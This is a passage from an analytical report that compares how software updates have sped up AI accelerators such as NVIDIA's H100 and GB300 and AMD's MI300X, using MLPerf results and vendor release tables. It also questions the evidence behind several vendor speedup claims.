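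The later gain is more relevant to language models. Between v4.0 and v5.0, a year apart, the H100's throughput on Llama 2 70B rose by a factor of 1.5. NVIDIA credits "full-stack optimizations" without listing them. The gain can't have come from a switch to FP4 multiplications, which the H100 doesn't support. AIwire's *MLPerf v5.0 Reflects the Shift Toward Reasoning in AI Inference* (2025) reports that the median score on the benchmark doubled over the same year and the best score rose by a factor of 3.3. Those increases reflect newer chips and FP4 as well as better software.

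NVIDIA also says the H200 "extends that increase to 1.6x." This could mean that the H200 became 1.6 times as fast as it had been, or that it is now 1.6 times as fast as the H100 was in v4.0. In the second case, the figure would include the benefit of the H200's larger and faster memory, so it is poor evidence of a software gain.

For the H100's 1.5-times speedup, NVIDIA's announcement gives neither the MLPerf entry numbers nor the scenario. The scenario matters because a server result can improve much more than an offline one, as it did on the GB300. Until someone matches the entries, it is safer to call the H100 result a "same-chip speedup".

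### The GB300 from v5.1 to v6.0

The GB300 has the best documented recent serving gains. NVIDIA reports these speeds for GB300 NVL72 systems in the closed division, in tokens per second per GPU:

| Model and scenario | v5.1 | v6.0 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
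| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

On both models, the server scenario gained much more than the offline one. The offline speed shows what the system can do with no response limit, so the ratio of server to offline speed indicates how much throughput it loses by having to answer quickly. For DeepSeek-R1, the server speed was 50% of the offline speed in v5.1 and 82% in v6.0. The server gain therefore splits into two factors:

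2.77 = 1.68 (general speedup) × 1.65 (smaller loss to the response limit)

For Llama 3.1 405B, the ratio rose from 76% to 96%, so the server gain of 1.52 times is 1.21 × 1.26.

In the v5.1 round, the GB300 ran DeepSeek-R1 45% faster per GPU than the GB200 offline but only 25% faster in the server scenario, which already indicated that something other than the chip was limiting server performance. The round was the first for both the GB300 and DeepSeek-R1, so engineers had had little time to tune the combination. Llama 3.1 405B, which had joined the suite a round earlier, gained much less.

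Faster kernels contribute to the factor of 1.65 along with better scheduling, because they let a server handle more requests within the latency limit. Suppose a decode step takes a fixed 20 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per request. With a limit of 80 milliseconds per token, the server can run 600 requests at once. If every step becomes 1.68 times as fast, it can run about 1,140, and throughput rises by a factor of 1.9. In the offline test, memory capacity limits the batch instead, so the gain would stay at 1.68. Faster kernels would therefore account for a factor of 1.13 (1.9 divided by 1.68) out of the 1.65 in this invented example.

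Better balancing probably explains much of the rest. NVIDIA credits the server and offline gains to faster kernels, fusion that reduced their number, and better balancing of prompts among GPUs. An offline system has all its prompts at the start and can arrange them to load the GPUs evenly, but a server has to take prompts as they arrive, so it has more to gain from better balancing.

NAND Research also attributes the 2.77-times speedup to disaggregated serving, Wide Expert Parallel, multi-token prediction and cache-aware routing. NVIDIA's post connects those four only with the new interactive test, which had no v5.1 result to compare with. NVIDIA's list is the better guide to what produced the speedup, though it doesn't give a percentage for any item.

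In the same round, Lambda's newer CUDA software brought a much smaller gain, making an eight-GPU B200 system 9% faster on Llama 3.1 8B than in v5.1. The model fits on one GPU and has no experts, so the splitting and balancing problems that slowed DeepSeek-R1 hardly arise.

### The change of submitter

Some of the GB300's 2.77-times gain may have come from machines in better condition, although NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page attributed it to "software optimizations alone." NVIDIA made the v5.1 submission itself, while the headline v6.0 result came from Nebius, a cloud company and NVIDIA partner. Nebius' *MLPerf® Inference v6.0* describes server acceptance tests and several stages of cluster validation, as well as software tuning and joint engineering with NVIDIA. Careful testing can find a slow GPU or a faulty link, and one slow GPU can hold up a whole group that shares a model's experts.

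The team tuning the software can affect performance as much as the choice of chip. Red Hat reports that its B200 entry for Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both text and images, beat the best entry on the newer B300 by 50% in the v6.0 server scenario.

NVIDIA's v6.0 results give a partial check. NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-R1 on four GB300 racks (288 GPUs) and reached 1,555,110 tokens per second in the server scenario and 2,494,310 offline, or about 5,400 and 8,660 per GPU. Between NVIDIA's own submissions, the server gain is 1.86 times and the offline gain 1.48 times, and server speed rises from 50% to 62% of offline speed. The server gain is therefore the offline gain of 1.48 times multiplied by a factor of about 1.25 from the rise in server speed relative to offline speed.

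This comparison removes one difference but introduces another, because the v5.1 entry used a single rack. Using more racks would normally lower the speed per GPU, if it had any effect, so the extra racks are unlikely to have inflated the gain. A software improvement of about 1.9 times in six months is therefore well supported. The further factor of 1.5 between NVIDIA's four-rack result and the headline result could reflect better tuning by Nebius, healthier machines or losses from running on four racks.

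The official records should help to separate these explanations, but the published references to them are inconsistent. The v5.1 baseline is entry 5.1-0072. For the v6.0 server result, NVIDIA's announcement cites entry 6.0-0081 beside the headline, but its table of speedups cites 6.0-0082 among its sources and omits 6.0-0081. The *MLPerf Benchmarks* page also cites 6.0-0082, and Nebius cites 6.0-0083 for a DeepSeek-R1 server result. If the headline system was a full rack of 72 GPUs, its entry should show a total of about 581,000 tokens per second.

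The four results in the table of speedups also come from three v6.0 entries, so the DeepSeek-R1 server and offline speeds may come from different systems. In that case, the 82% would partly reflect a difference between submitters. Both speeds in NVIDIA's four-rack entry come from the same system, so it doesn't have this problem.

### What v6.1 adds

MLCommons released Inference v6.1 on September 16, 2026. The updated version of NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software raised performance by up to 1.6 times over v6.0. It also reports further gains made after the submission deadline, which MLPerf's reviewers haven't checked, and that 288 GB300 GPUs kept 99% of the per-GPU throughput of a single rack. If the same was possible in v6.0, the gap between NVIDIA's four-rack result and Nebius's result owes little to scale and more to tuning.

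NVIDIA doesn't say which model, scenario or system the 1.6x speedup applies to. It cites the same three entries, 6.1-0073, 6.1-0074 and 6.1-0106, for all its v6.1 claims, including a claim about the new Vera Rubin chips. Multiplying 2.77 by 1.6 to get a 4.4x speedup for the GB300 in a year is valid only if both gains were for DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario.

A rule change may also have contributed. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), citing MLCommons, reports that v6.1 now allows speculative decoding in two interactive tests. If the 1.6 times speedup comes from one of those tests, some of it may be due to a technique that submitters could have used earlier had the rules allowed it. A server or offline result for the same model on the same number of GB300s would be better evidence of how much the software improved between the two rounds.

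## AMD's MI300X: gains on a less mature software stack

Most of the speedups described so far come from NVIDIA, whose chips already had mature software. AMD launched the MI300X, a data-center GPU that competes with the H100, in December 2023 with much less developed software. MLPerf results don't show that the MI300X gained more from software updates than the H100 did, as would be expected if immature software leaves more of a chip's capacity unused. Ordinary users of AMD's public releases probably saw very large gains, but mostly because AMD fixed bugs that its own benchmark teams could avoid.

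### Paper speed and measured speed

The MI300X has stronger specifications than the H100, but it multiplied matrices more slowly in five months of tests for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024, *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*).

| | MI300X | H100 | MI300X relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 80 GB | 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 5.3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.6 |
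| BF16 peak | 1,307 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 1.3 |
| BF16 multiplication, measured | about 620 TFLOP/s | about 720 TFLOP/s | 0.86 |
| FP8 multiplication, measured | about 990 TFLOP/s | about 1,280 TFLOP/s | 0.77 |

In BF16, the H100 reached 73% of its peak and the MI300X reached 47% of its own. In FP8, where SemiAnalysis puts the MI300X's peak 30% above the H100's, the H100 reached 65% and the MI300X 38%.

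The tests used matrix shapes from Meta's training of Llama 70B, cleared the chip's cache between runs, and took the median speed. A popular benchmark had shown the two chips nearly equal in speed, but it didn't clear the cache properly and reported only the fastest run.

Software may not be able to close the whole gap. AMD's peak figure assumes a clock speed of 2,100 MHz, and a chip doing heavy arithmetic can hit its power limit before reaching that speed. For MLPerf Inference v5.1, Arunachalam and colleagues capped the MI325X, a version of the MI300X with more memory, at 1,700 MHz on Llama 2 70B because that gave the best performance. At that speed, even perfect kernels could reach only 81% of the specified peak.

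Patel and colleagues also trained four models on a single eight-GPU server: a small GPT, Llama 3 8B, four layers of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. They wrote ordinary PyTorch code because few users would adopt the custom settings that companies use for MLPerf. They measured throughput without checking how well the models learned, and they gave the MI300X larger batches, which slightly favored it.

The MI300X was tested with four software builds: the stable public release, a custom build that AMD engineers had prepared by November 25, a public test build from December 19, and an unfinished development build from December 21. With the first three, NVIDIA's H100 and newer H200 both beat it on every model in BF16 and were more than 2.5 times as fast on Mistral 7B. With the December 21 build, the MI300X beat both on the two Llama tests and was only slightly slower than the H100 on Mistral. Its speed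 on Mistral must therefore have more than doubled between the November 25 and December 21 builds.

This is the clearest independent measurement of a software gain on the MI300X, and most of the gain came from adding missing software rather than tuning existing code. In Mistral's attention, each token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens, and PyTorch's FlexAttention feature skips the unneeded calculations. FlexAttention had worked on NVIDIA's chips since August but was still unreliable on AMD's, and the December 21 build used a separate attention library. Few users could have gotten this gain at the time, because the build took about five hours to compile and AMD hadn't yet merged the code into its main version.

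For a couple of months in mid-2024, the attention kernel that AMD's documentation recommended ran at less than 20 TFLOP/s, under 2% of the MI300X's peak. PyTorch has two standard functions for the same matrix multiplication, and on AMD chips the one most people use called a slow library, rocBLAS, while the other called the faster hipBLASLt. AMD fixed this after SemiAnalysis reported it. Even after the fix, the libraries chose the wrong kernel for most matrix shapes, so users had to run a search for better kernels, which took an hour or two, and repeat it whenever they changed their code.

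With two servers of each type, the H100s were 10–25% faster. Some of that gap comes from hardware, because an MI300X can send only 64 GB per second to any single GPU in its server, while an H100 can send 450. But AMD had also given its communication software, RCCL, little support. Its team had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while the team behind NVIDIA's equivalent, NCCL, could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s.

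AMD's engineers had helped throughout the tests, and shortly before publication the company asked for a delay so the results could include the December 21 build. SemiAnalysis agreed but argued that readers should judge the chip by its public releases. After publication, Patel met AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, for 90 minutes. Su acknowledged the gaps in the software, according to Patel's account in The Decoder (2024). Four months later, *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reported that AMD was working with more urgency.

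### Llama 2 70B inference, v4.1 to v6.0

AMD's first MLPerf result for the MI300X came in August 2024, eight months after the chip's launch. The company entered only one model, Llama 2 70B, according to AIwire's *AMD Achieves Strong MLPerf Inference Results with Instinct MI300X GPUs* (2024). TechSpot reports that eight chips reached 21,028 tokens per second in the server scenario and 23,514 offline, slightly below the H100.

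Progressive Robot's *AMD Instinct MI300X Makes First Appearance In MLPerf v4.1 AI Benchmarks* adds a result with a newer AMD host processor. Dell's *Unveiling the World's First MLPerf 4.1 Performance Results for AMD Instinct MI300X* gives the result for a server with Intel processors. MangoBoost, which sells serving software, submitted the next MI300X results in April 2025, from a cluster of four servers.

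| Round | Submitter and host processor | GPUs | Server, tokens/s per GPU | Offline, tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1 | AMD, EPYC "Genoa" | 8 | 2,629 | 2,939 |
| v4.1 | AMD, EPYC "Turin" | 8 | 2,753 | 3,014 |
| v4.1 | Dell, Intel Xeon | 8 | 2,486 | 2,835 |
| v5.0 | MangoBoost | 32 | 2,907 | 3,224 |

MangoBoost's offline result was 10% faster per GPU than AMD's Genoa entry and 7% faster than its Turin entry. In the server scenario, the gains were 11% and 6%. The number format stayed at FP8, but the submitter and the number of servers changed, and MangoBoost used its own program, LLMBoost. Splitting requests among four servers usually slows them slightly, so the software may have improved by more than these figures. However, v4.1 server-scenario results already differ by up to 11% within the round, depending on the submitter and the host processor, so the comparison is weak evidence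 of any particular software gain.

MangoBoost advertised a 24% lead over the best result from 32 H100s, which was 82,749 tokens per second. Four copies of AMD's v4.1 Genoa server would already have been 14% ahead of that H100 result, so most of the lead wasn't new.

In v5.1, Dell and MangoBoost entered MI300X systems again. AMD's *Accelerating Generative AI* (2025) puts them within 1% of AMD's reference performance but gives no separate speeds. AMD's other figures allow a rough estimate of the offline speed:

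1. Four servers with the newer MI355X were 3.4 times as fast as MangoBoost's four MI300X servers in v5.0, which puts them at about 351,000 tokens per second.
2. They were also 3.9 times as fast as one MI355X server, which in turn was 2.7 times as fast as one MI325X server. The MI325X server therefore produced about 33,300 tokens per second.
3. MangoBoost's mixed cluster of four MI300X and two MI325X servers produced 169,197 tokens per second. AMD calls this 94% of what the servers would produce separately, so the separate total is about 180,000.
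4. Subtracting two MI325X servers leaves about 113,000 for the four MI300X servers, or 28,300 each.

That is about 3,540 tokens per second per GPU, 1.2 times AMD's Genoa result from a year earlier. The estimate assumes that the 94% applies to the offline scenario, and rounding in AMD's ratios could shift it by about 3%. This comparison is still better than the one with v5.0 in one respect, because each result comes from a single server.

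In MLPerf v6.0, Dell and MangoBoost combined the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X in one system. StorageReview reports that it reached 141,521 tokens per second in the server scenario and 151,843 offline. Most of that speed could have come from the newer chips, so these totals can't be compared with earlier MI300X results to measure software gains.

### Fine-tuning in Training v5.0 and v5.1

AMD had never entered MLPerf Training when SemiAnalysis published its tests, and Patel and colleagues urged it to do so. AMD made its first submission in June 2025, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

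AMD (2025) lists three partner results on eight MI300Xs: 28.99 minutes for Dell, 29.6 for MangoBoost and 30.42 for Oracle. XPU.pub's *Mario Kart with Llamas* describes the chip as slightly slower than the H100 on this test. MangoBoost also finished in 16.32 minutes on 16 chips and 10.92 on 32. The 32-chip run used 349 GPU-minutes, 48% more than MangoBoost's eight-chip run, so only the eight-chip times are comparable with AMD's own entries.

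AMD entered the same benchmark five months later in v5.1, and its *Posts tagged MLPerf* describes the MI300X result as improved. AMD reports that the MI355X finished in 10.18 minutes, 2.8 times as fast as the MI300X, which implies a time of about 28.5 minutes for the older chip. WhatPSU's *AMD Instinct MI350 Series Debuts in MLPerf 5.1 Training Benchmarks* puts the MI300X at nearly 28 minutes.

According to AMD (2026), the MI355X became 19% faster between v5.1 and v6.0, making it 3.5 times as fast as AMD's first MI300X entry, in v5.0. These figures imply times of about 8.6 minutes for the MI355X in v6.0 and about 30 minutes for the MI300X in v5.0, so the gain on the MI300X was roughly 5–7%.

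AMD submitted both entries, and both used 8-bit numbers on a single eight-GPU server. They are therefore the best-matched pair for the MI300X, but the 5–7% gain is no larger than the typical noise in comparing two training scores. The batch size may also have changed, because AMD reduced memory use partly to fit larger batches.

There is no later pair of MLPerf results to compare on the MI300X. In MLPerf v6.0, Oracle (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1 on 512 MI300Xs in 74.44 minutes, but that was the first such result on the chip. AMD's own v6.0 entries used the MI325X and newer GPUs. *Posts by Sathish Sanjeevi* notes that by November 2026, AMD's own v6.1 entries used only the MI355X and MI350X.

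### What AMD changed

AMD had much the same kinds of waste to remove as NVIDIA, starting with matrix multiplication. For Training v5.1, it built an automated system to find tile sizes and instruction orders that leave fewer idle cycles, then added the resulting kernels to hipBLASLt. For inference on the MI325X, it rearranged the weights in memory after loading them so kernels could bypass the small on-chip memory that threads share.

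AMD collects many of its fastest kernels in AITER, a library that serving and training programs can call directly. Some come from Composable Kernel, a library of parts for building fused operations. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B, AMD combined four steps into one kernel: gathering an expert's tokens, the first multiplication, the activation function and scaling. It also sorted tokens by expert in parallel. Arunachalam and colleagues report that the kernel work raised the whole model's throughput by 23%, again on the MI325X.

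Most of the remaining inference work targeted the host CPU. AMD's entries run on vLLM, an open-source serving program that decides which requests to process at each step. AMD compiled vLLM's Python scheduler into faster machine code and used HipGraph, its counterpart to CUDA Graphs. For Llama 3.1 405B, it also had vLLM schedule several steps at a time.

That model's prompts range from 476 to 19,988 tokens, so AMD sorted them by length and alternated long and short ones to balance the load. On the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, much of an 8% offline gain came from turning off the lock that normally lets only one Python thread run at a time. AMD's posts describe these changes for the MI325X and MI355X but don't report their effect on the MI300X.

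For training, AMD wrote a faster version of FlashAttention for BF16 and sped up the SwiGLU activation function and the calculation of the model's error. It also stored the results of the forward pass in 8 bits and improved how its version of Transformer Engine caches weights. Together these changes freed enough memory to avoid recalculating anything on the backward pass.

The most dramatic improvement AMD lists came from fixing a badly configured data loader, which cut each validation step from 15 minutes to three. This fix probably had no effect on the comparison between rounds. A complete v5.0 fine-tuning run took only about half an hour, so that entry almost certainly didn't have the problem.

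### AMD's claims outside MLPerf

AMD's largest reported gains are for individual kernels, new models, or hardware and software combined. At the MI300X's launch, AMD (2023) promised a gain of about eight times from ROCm 6, but that figure compared the new chip and software with the previous generation, so it doesn't show how much ROCm 6 sped up any one chip.

AMD (2025) reports that the MI300X ran DeepSeek-R1 four times as fast after 14 days of optimization. Both measurements used the same chip, so this could well be a real software gain. But the baseline came from the first days after DeepSeek-R1's release, before AMD had tuned its kernels for the model. The announcement doesn't give the batch size or response limits.

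According to the same announcement, AITER makes decoder execution up to 17 times faster and attention up to 14 times faster, but whole language models just over twice as fast. Most users may see a smaller gain than that. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) cites an AMD analysis from February 2026 in which AITER and related work raised single-server throughput to 1.08–1.2 times that of the standard configuration. AMD's *AI Blogs* advertises matrix kernels 150–250% faster on the MI300X for users who tune hipBLASLt themselves. Gains that large suggest the library's default kernel was a poor choice for the matrix shape being tuned.

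AMD describes a dramatic leap in training performance from ROCm 7, a claim that fine-tuning results partly test. Between the two Training rounds, AMD moved from ROCm 6.4 to 7.0, upgraded PyTorch and Transformer Engine, and rewrote several kernels. Together, these changes improved fine-tuning performance on the MI300X by about 5–7%. Newer chips had much more to gain from ROCm 7 because it added support for the MI350 series and its low-precision formats.

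AMD also publishes MI300X serving speeds for dated software packages. It tested its December 2025 package, with ROCm 7.0.0 and vLLM 0.11.2, on eight 750-watt chips under maximum load. One test ran Llama 3.1 70B in FP8 with 128-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. These conditions are specific enough that comparing the result with the same test in an older edition of the page would give a usable software-only speedup. AMD's *Optimized ROCm Docker for Distributed AI Training* claims that eight MI300Xs trained DeepSeekV2-Lite 1.29 times as fast as eight H100s, but that comparison does not measure change over time.

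Independent serving tests include the MI300X. Chen, Patel and colleagues found in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (2025) that the better chip depended on the task. Later that year, SemiAnalysis launched InferenceMAX, a benchmark meant to track software progress, and its first release included both the MI300X and the H100. But most of the progress Shan and colleagues describe is on the MI355X, including rapid gains on DeepSeek V4 in the model's first 47 days.

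### Does a less mature stack improve faster?

The multiplication tests suggest that it should. If both chips rose to 80% of their BF16 peak, the MI300X would become 1.7 times as fast and the H100 only 1.1 times. But the MLPerf results point the other way:

| Chip and work | Rounds | Speedup | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Llama 2 70B inference | v4.0 to v5.0 (12 months) | 1.5 | NVIDIA doesn't name the scenario |
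| MI300X, Llama 2 70B offline | v4.1 to v5.0 (7 months) | 1.07–1.10 | Different submitter, server count and serving program |
| MI300X, Llama 2 70B offline | v4.1 to v5.1 (12 months) | about 1.2 | Estimated from rounded ratios; different submitters |
| MI325X, Llama 2 70B offline | v5.0 to v5.1 (5 months) | 1.02 | Short interval |
| H100, BERT training | v2.1 to v3.0 (7 months) | 1.17 | The baseline was a preview |
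| MI300X, Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | v5.0 to v5.1 (5 months) | 1.05–1.07 | Estimated; within the noise |

None of these pairs compares the two chips at the same age on the same workload. The H100's 1.5x gain, which AIwire also reports, began about 18 months after the chip's first MLPerf results. MLPerf had no Llama 2 70B test when the H100 was as young as the MI300X was in v4.1. There are too few comparable pairs to rank the chips by rate of improvement, but the MLPerf results show no sign that the MI300X improved faster.

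A likely reason is that AMD entered late, with software its engineers had already tuned. They had eight months after launch to prepare for Inference v4.1 and 18 for Training v5.0. They could also choose kernels by hand or use fixes that weren't public yet. One fix for a crash in PyTorch's attention was in AMD's internal builds on May 30, 2024, but didn't reach any public version until October. Much of the early improvement therefore came before AMD's first score, or in public releases that MLPerf doesn't measure.

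Software speedups may depend as much on the age of the workload as on the age of the chip. Llama 2 70B was new to MLPerf when the H100's 12-month gain began, so NVIDIA's software for that test was also new. AMD's fourfold gain on DeepSeek-R1 started from similarly new code. By the time AMD submitted Llama 2 70B, the model was more than a year old and a common target for optimization.

Better evidence should be possible without new hardware. Dell entered single MI300X servers in both Inference v4.1 and v5.1, so comparing those entries could replace the estimate of 1.2 if the host processor and serving program match. For training, AMD published software containers for v5.0 and instructions for repeating the v5.1 runs on the MI300X with ROCm 7, so anyone with one eight-GPU MI300X server could compare the two rounds' software directly.

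## How large the gains become over a chip's life

Most same-chip comparisons cover a single interval of a few months to a year, too short to show how long software keeps making a chip faster. The H100 has the longest record. NVIDIA trained GPT-3 on 512 H100s in four MLPerf rounds, and the company has published H100 speeds for successive releases of NVIDIA's training software. On GPT-3, the chip became roughly 1.3 times as fast in a year and then almost stopped improving. Software has since brought larger gains on newer kinds of model, mostly on newer chips.

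### GPT-3 on 512 H100s

| Round | Minutes | Speed relative to v3.0 | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| v3.0, June 2023 | 64.3 | 1.00 | about 715 |
| v3.1, November 2023 | about 58 | about 1.11 | 797 |
| v4.0, June 2024 | about 51 | 1.27 | 904 |
| v4.1, November 2024 | about 49 | 1.3 | not reported |

NVIDIA gave the first time directly. The others are estimates based on the gains in its later posts: about 10% less time in the v3.1 post, then speedups over v3.0 of 27% in the v4.0 post and 1.3 times in the v4.1 post. The 715 TFLOP/s for v3.0 is inferred from the later throughput figures.

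The throughput column helps to rule out changes in how quickly the model learned as a cause of the speedups. Between v3.1 and v4.0, each chip's arithmetic per second rose by 13% and the run became about 14% faster, so nearly all the gain came from running the work faster. A change in number format is harder to rule out, because the v3.0 entry used FP8 for only some layers and NVIDIA doesn't say whether later entries moved more of them to 8 bits.

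NVIDIA credits its v4.0 gains to better FP8 kernels, a faster attention kernel in cuDNN, an optimizer adapted to FP8, and more overlap between arithmetic and communication. Another 4% came from a power setting. During large multiplications, an H100 can reach its power limit before its Tensor Cores reach full speed. NVIDIA shifted power from the chip's L2 cache to its SMs, which let the chip run at a higher clock speed with the same total power. Any H100 owner can change this setting with one command.

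The series flattens after v4.0. The rise from 1.27 to 1.3 is smaller than MLPerf's noise, and 1.3 is a rounded figure. NVIDIA was still working on software for the chip, since it reports more flexible tile sizes in cuBLAS for that round.

On the largest clusters, better software mostly offset the efficiency lost to scale. In v4.0, 11,616 H100s finished GPT-3 in 3.4 minutes, or about 39,500 GPU-minutes. A year earlier, 3,584 H100s had used 39,100 GPU-minutes. A cluster three times as large would normally lose more time to communication and host delays, but this one did almost as much work per GPU-minute. NVIDIA's language-model entries used CUDA Graphs for the first time in that round, which helped most at this scale.

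The same chip improved much faster on a newer benchmark. The image generator Stable Diffusion v2 joined MLPerf in v3.1, and seven months later 1,024 H100s trained it 1.8 times as fast. GPT-3 training became about 14% faster over the same months. The benchmark's age might explain the difference, since the chip was the same age in both cases.

### The same model on released software

MLPerf results show what NVIDIA's engineers can achieve when they tune an entry for one test. Patel and Nishball came closer to what customers get by measuring GPT-3 training with successive releases of NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for training large models, from January to December 2024.

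The tests used 128 H100s in NVIDIA's Eos cluster and scripts from NVIDIA's benchmarking team, so they aren't fully independent. The chips were divided into four groups of 32, and each group held a copy of the model. Each training step used 256 texts of 2,048 tokens. Within a group, every layer was split over four chips. Splitting each layer over all eight chips in a server would have halved the inner dimension of the multiplications from 3,072 to 1,536, giving each chip too little arithmetic for the data it moved.

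Patel and Nishball report that BF16 MFU rose from 34% to 54%, a 57% gain in throughput. FP8 MFU rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, a 34% gain. They credit fused kernels in cuDNN and cuBLAS, and NCCL communication routines that occupy fewer SMs.

Because BF16 gained more, FP8's advantage shrank. Multiplying each MFU by the peak for its format gives 584 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 336 in BF16 in January, a ratio of 1.74. By December, the figures were 782 and 534, a ratio of 1.46. A team that tested both formats in January would have overestimated FP8's advantage in December.

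At a fixed $1.42 per GPU-hour, the FP8 gain cut the cost of training on a million tokens from 72 cents to 54.2 cents. Training GPT-3 on its original 300 billion tokens would have cost about $218,000 with the January software and $162,000 with December's.

### How far released software lags the benchmark

NVIDIA's MLPerf entry of November 2023 reached 797 TFLOP/s per H100, or 40% of the chip's FP8 peak. NVIDIA says the entry used NeMo. In Patel and Nishball's test, NeMo reached only 584 TFLOP/s in January 2024 and was still slightly below the MLPerf figure in December. Taken at face value, these results mean that customers waited more than a year for speed that NVIDIA's benchmark team already had.

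NVIDIA's own release tables show that much of this gap came from the size of the test. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* covers release 24.07, whose number stands for July 2024. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* covers 24.09, later editions cover 24.12 and 25.07, and NVIDIA's *Performance Summary Archive* has the releases after that. They give these speeds for the H100 in FP8, in tokens per second per GPU:

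| Release | GPT-3, 128 GPUs | GPT-3, 512 GPUs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.07 | 716 | 825 | 12,273 | 1,524 |
| 24.09 | 747 | 845 | 13,443 | 1,557 |
| 24.12 | 794 | 850 | 14,064 | 1,633 |
| 25.07 | – | – | 14,340 | 1,663 |
| 25.11 | – | – | 14,451 | 1,602 |
| 26.02.01 | – | – | – | 1,639 |

In release 24.07, GPT-3 ran 15% faster per chip on 512 GPUs than on 128. The larger test used a batch eight times as big, so each group of 32 chips handled 128 texts per step instead of 64. The chips therefore combined their gradients and updated the parameters half as often for the same number of tokens. Each group also processed two texts at a time, which made the multiplications larger.

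If the same 15% applied in January, the released software would have reached about 670 TFLOP/s on 512 chips. MLPerf's 797 TFLOP/s would then have been about 19% higher, compared with 36% in the raw figures.

The delay also looks shorter on 512 GPUs. NVIDIA's tables omit the TFLOP/s for that test, but assuming the same arithmetic per token as in the smaller test, release 24.07 ran at about 888 TFLOP/s, well above MLPerf's 797 eight months earlier. Release 24.09, at about 911, matched MLPerf's next level, 904 in June 2024. So the lag was at most about eight months for the first level and perhaps three for the second.

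These comparisons are still loose. The tables don't show whether the tests used the power setting that added 4% in MLPerf. Patel and Nishball's December cost implies about 728 tokens per second per chip, while NVIDIA lists 794 for release 24.12 on what appears to be the same setup. Patel and Nishball may have used an older release for their last test, or another setting may have differed.

Real training runs can be slower than either kind of test. Patel and Nishball cite Meta's figures for Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s at a BF16 MFU of 41%. In a later phase, Meta trained the model on texts of 131,072 tokens, each spread over 16 servers, and the extra communication reduced MFU to 38%. In the benchmark, the same model reached about 54% on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s.

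Newer software may explain part of that difference, but Meta's cluster was also at least seven times as large. Patel and Nishball estimate that pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would cost $29.1 million at the benchmark's speed. At 41% MFU and the same hourly cost, it would be about $38 million. A developer whose run has already finished can't recover any of the difference through a later software release.

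### When the H100 stopped improving

Speeds in the Llama columns level off as they did in MLPerf's GPT-3 series, but slightly later. Llama 3 8B became 15% faster between July and December 2024, then only 3% faster over the next 11 months. Llama 3 70B gained 7%, then stayed within about 2% of its December 2024 speed for more than a year. Patel and Nishball likewise found only a slight improvement on Llama 3 8B between November 2024 and April 2025, nearly two years after customers began installing the chip in large numbers.

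NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* reports that the H100 trained Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama model, at 314 tokens per second in release 24.09 and 326 in release 26.06. That is a 4% gain in 21 months, though the later test used more chips and a larger batch.

Tokens per second is the right unit here because NVIDIA changed its method of counting arithmetic operations in 2025. Its throughput figure for Llama 3 8B fell from 814 TFLOP/s in release 24.12 to 744 in release 25.11, although each chip was processing more tokens per second. The drop in operations counted per token matches half the arithmetic in attention, so NVIDIA probably stopped counting each token's comparisons with later tokens.

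The H100 stopped improving at 744 TFLOP/s, 38% of its specified FP8 peak. Software can't reach all of the remaining 62%, because some operations stay in 16 bits and heavy arithmetic runs into the power limit. But even BF16 training, at 54% of its peak, could have become about 1.5 times as fast.

A likely reason for the plateau is that engineers had more to gain elsewhere. Optimization takes a large fixed effort. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that NVIDIA simulated more than 250,000 configurations and used about 1.4 million GPU-hours to speed up one model's serving on the GB200. The search produced 38 major improvements, most of which also apply to other models. Such effort is most worthwhile for a chip that customers are still buying and a model they have just started to run.

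An old chip can still speed up suddenly on a newer model. The H100's throughput on Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, rose from 5,113 to 9,058 tokens per second between releases 26.02 and 26.02.01, with the same settings in both tests. A 1.77-fold increase between two versions of one release looks more like a repaired defect than the result of months of tuning, though the customer gets the same speedup either way.

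### The GB300's first year

NVIDIA's GB300 is much earlier in its life. NVIDIA reports that software made it 1.5 times as fast at pretraining DeepSeek-V3 in six months. The release tables supply the details for 256 GPUs:

| Release | Tokens/s per GPU | TFLOP/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 25.11 | 4,357 | 1,088 |
| 26.02.01 | 4,691 | 1,219 |
| 26.06 | 6,338 | 1,648 |
| 26.08 | 6,288 | 1,635 |

From November 2025 to June 2026, the gain is 1.51 times measured in arithmetic and 1.45 times measured in tokens. The two figures differ because the November test left out multi-token prediction, which adds about 4% to the arithmetic for each token. The gain also includes a change in number format, since NVIDIA moved attention to 8 bits during this period.

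Most of the improvement came in a burst before MLPerf Training v6.0 in June. Release 26.08, which NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* covers, was no faster than 26.06. Two months is too short to establish a plateau, but the pause shows that a 1.5-times speedup in one half-year can't safely be extrapolated to the next.

The same tables allow a comparison across models. These are the speedups in tokens per second between releases 26.02.01 and 26.08, about six months apart, with the same number of chips, the same batch size and the same 8-bit format:

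| Mixture-of-experts model | GB300 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.06 | not listed |

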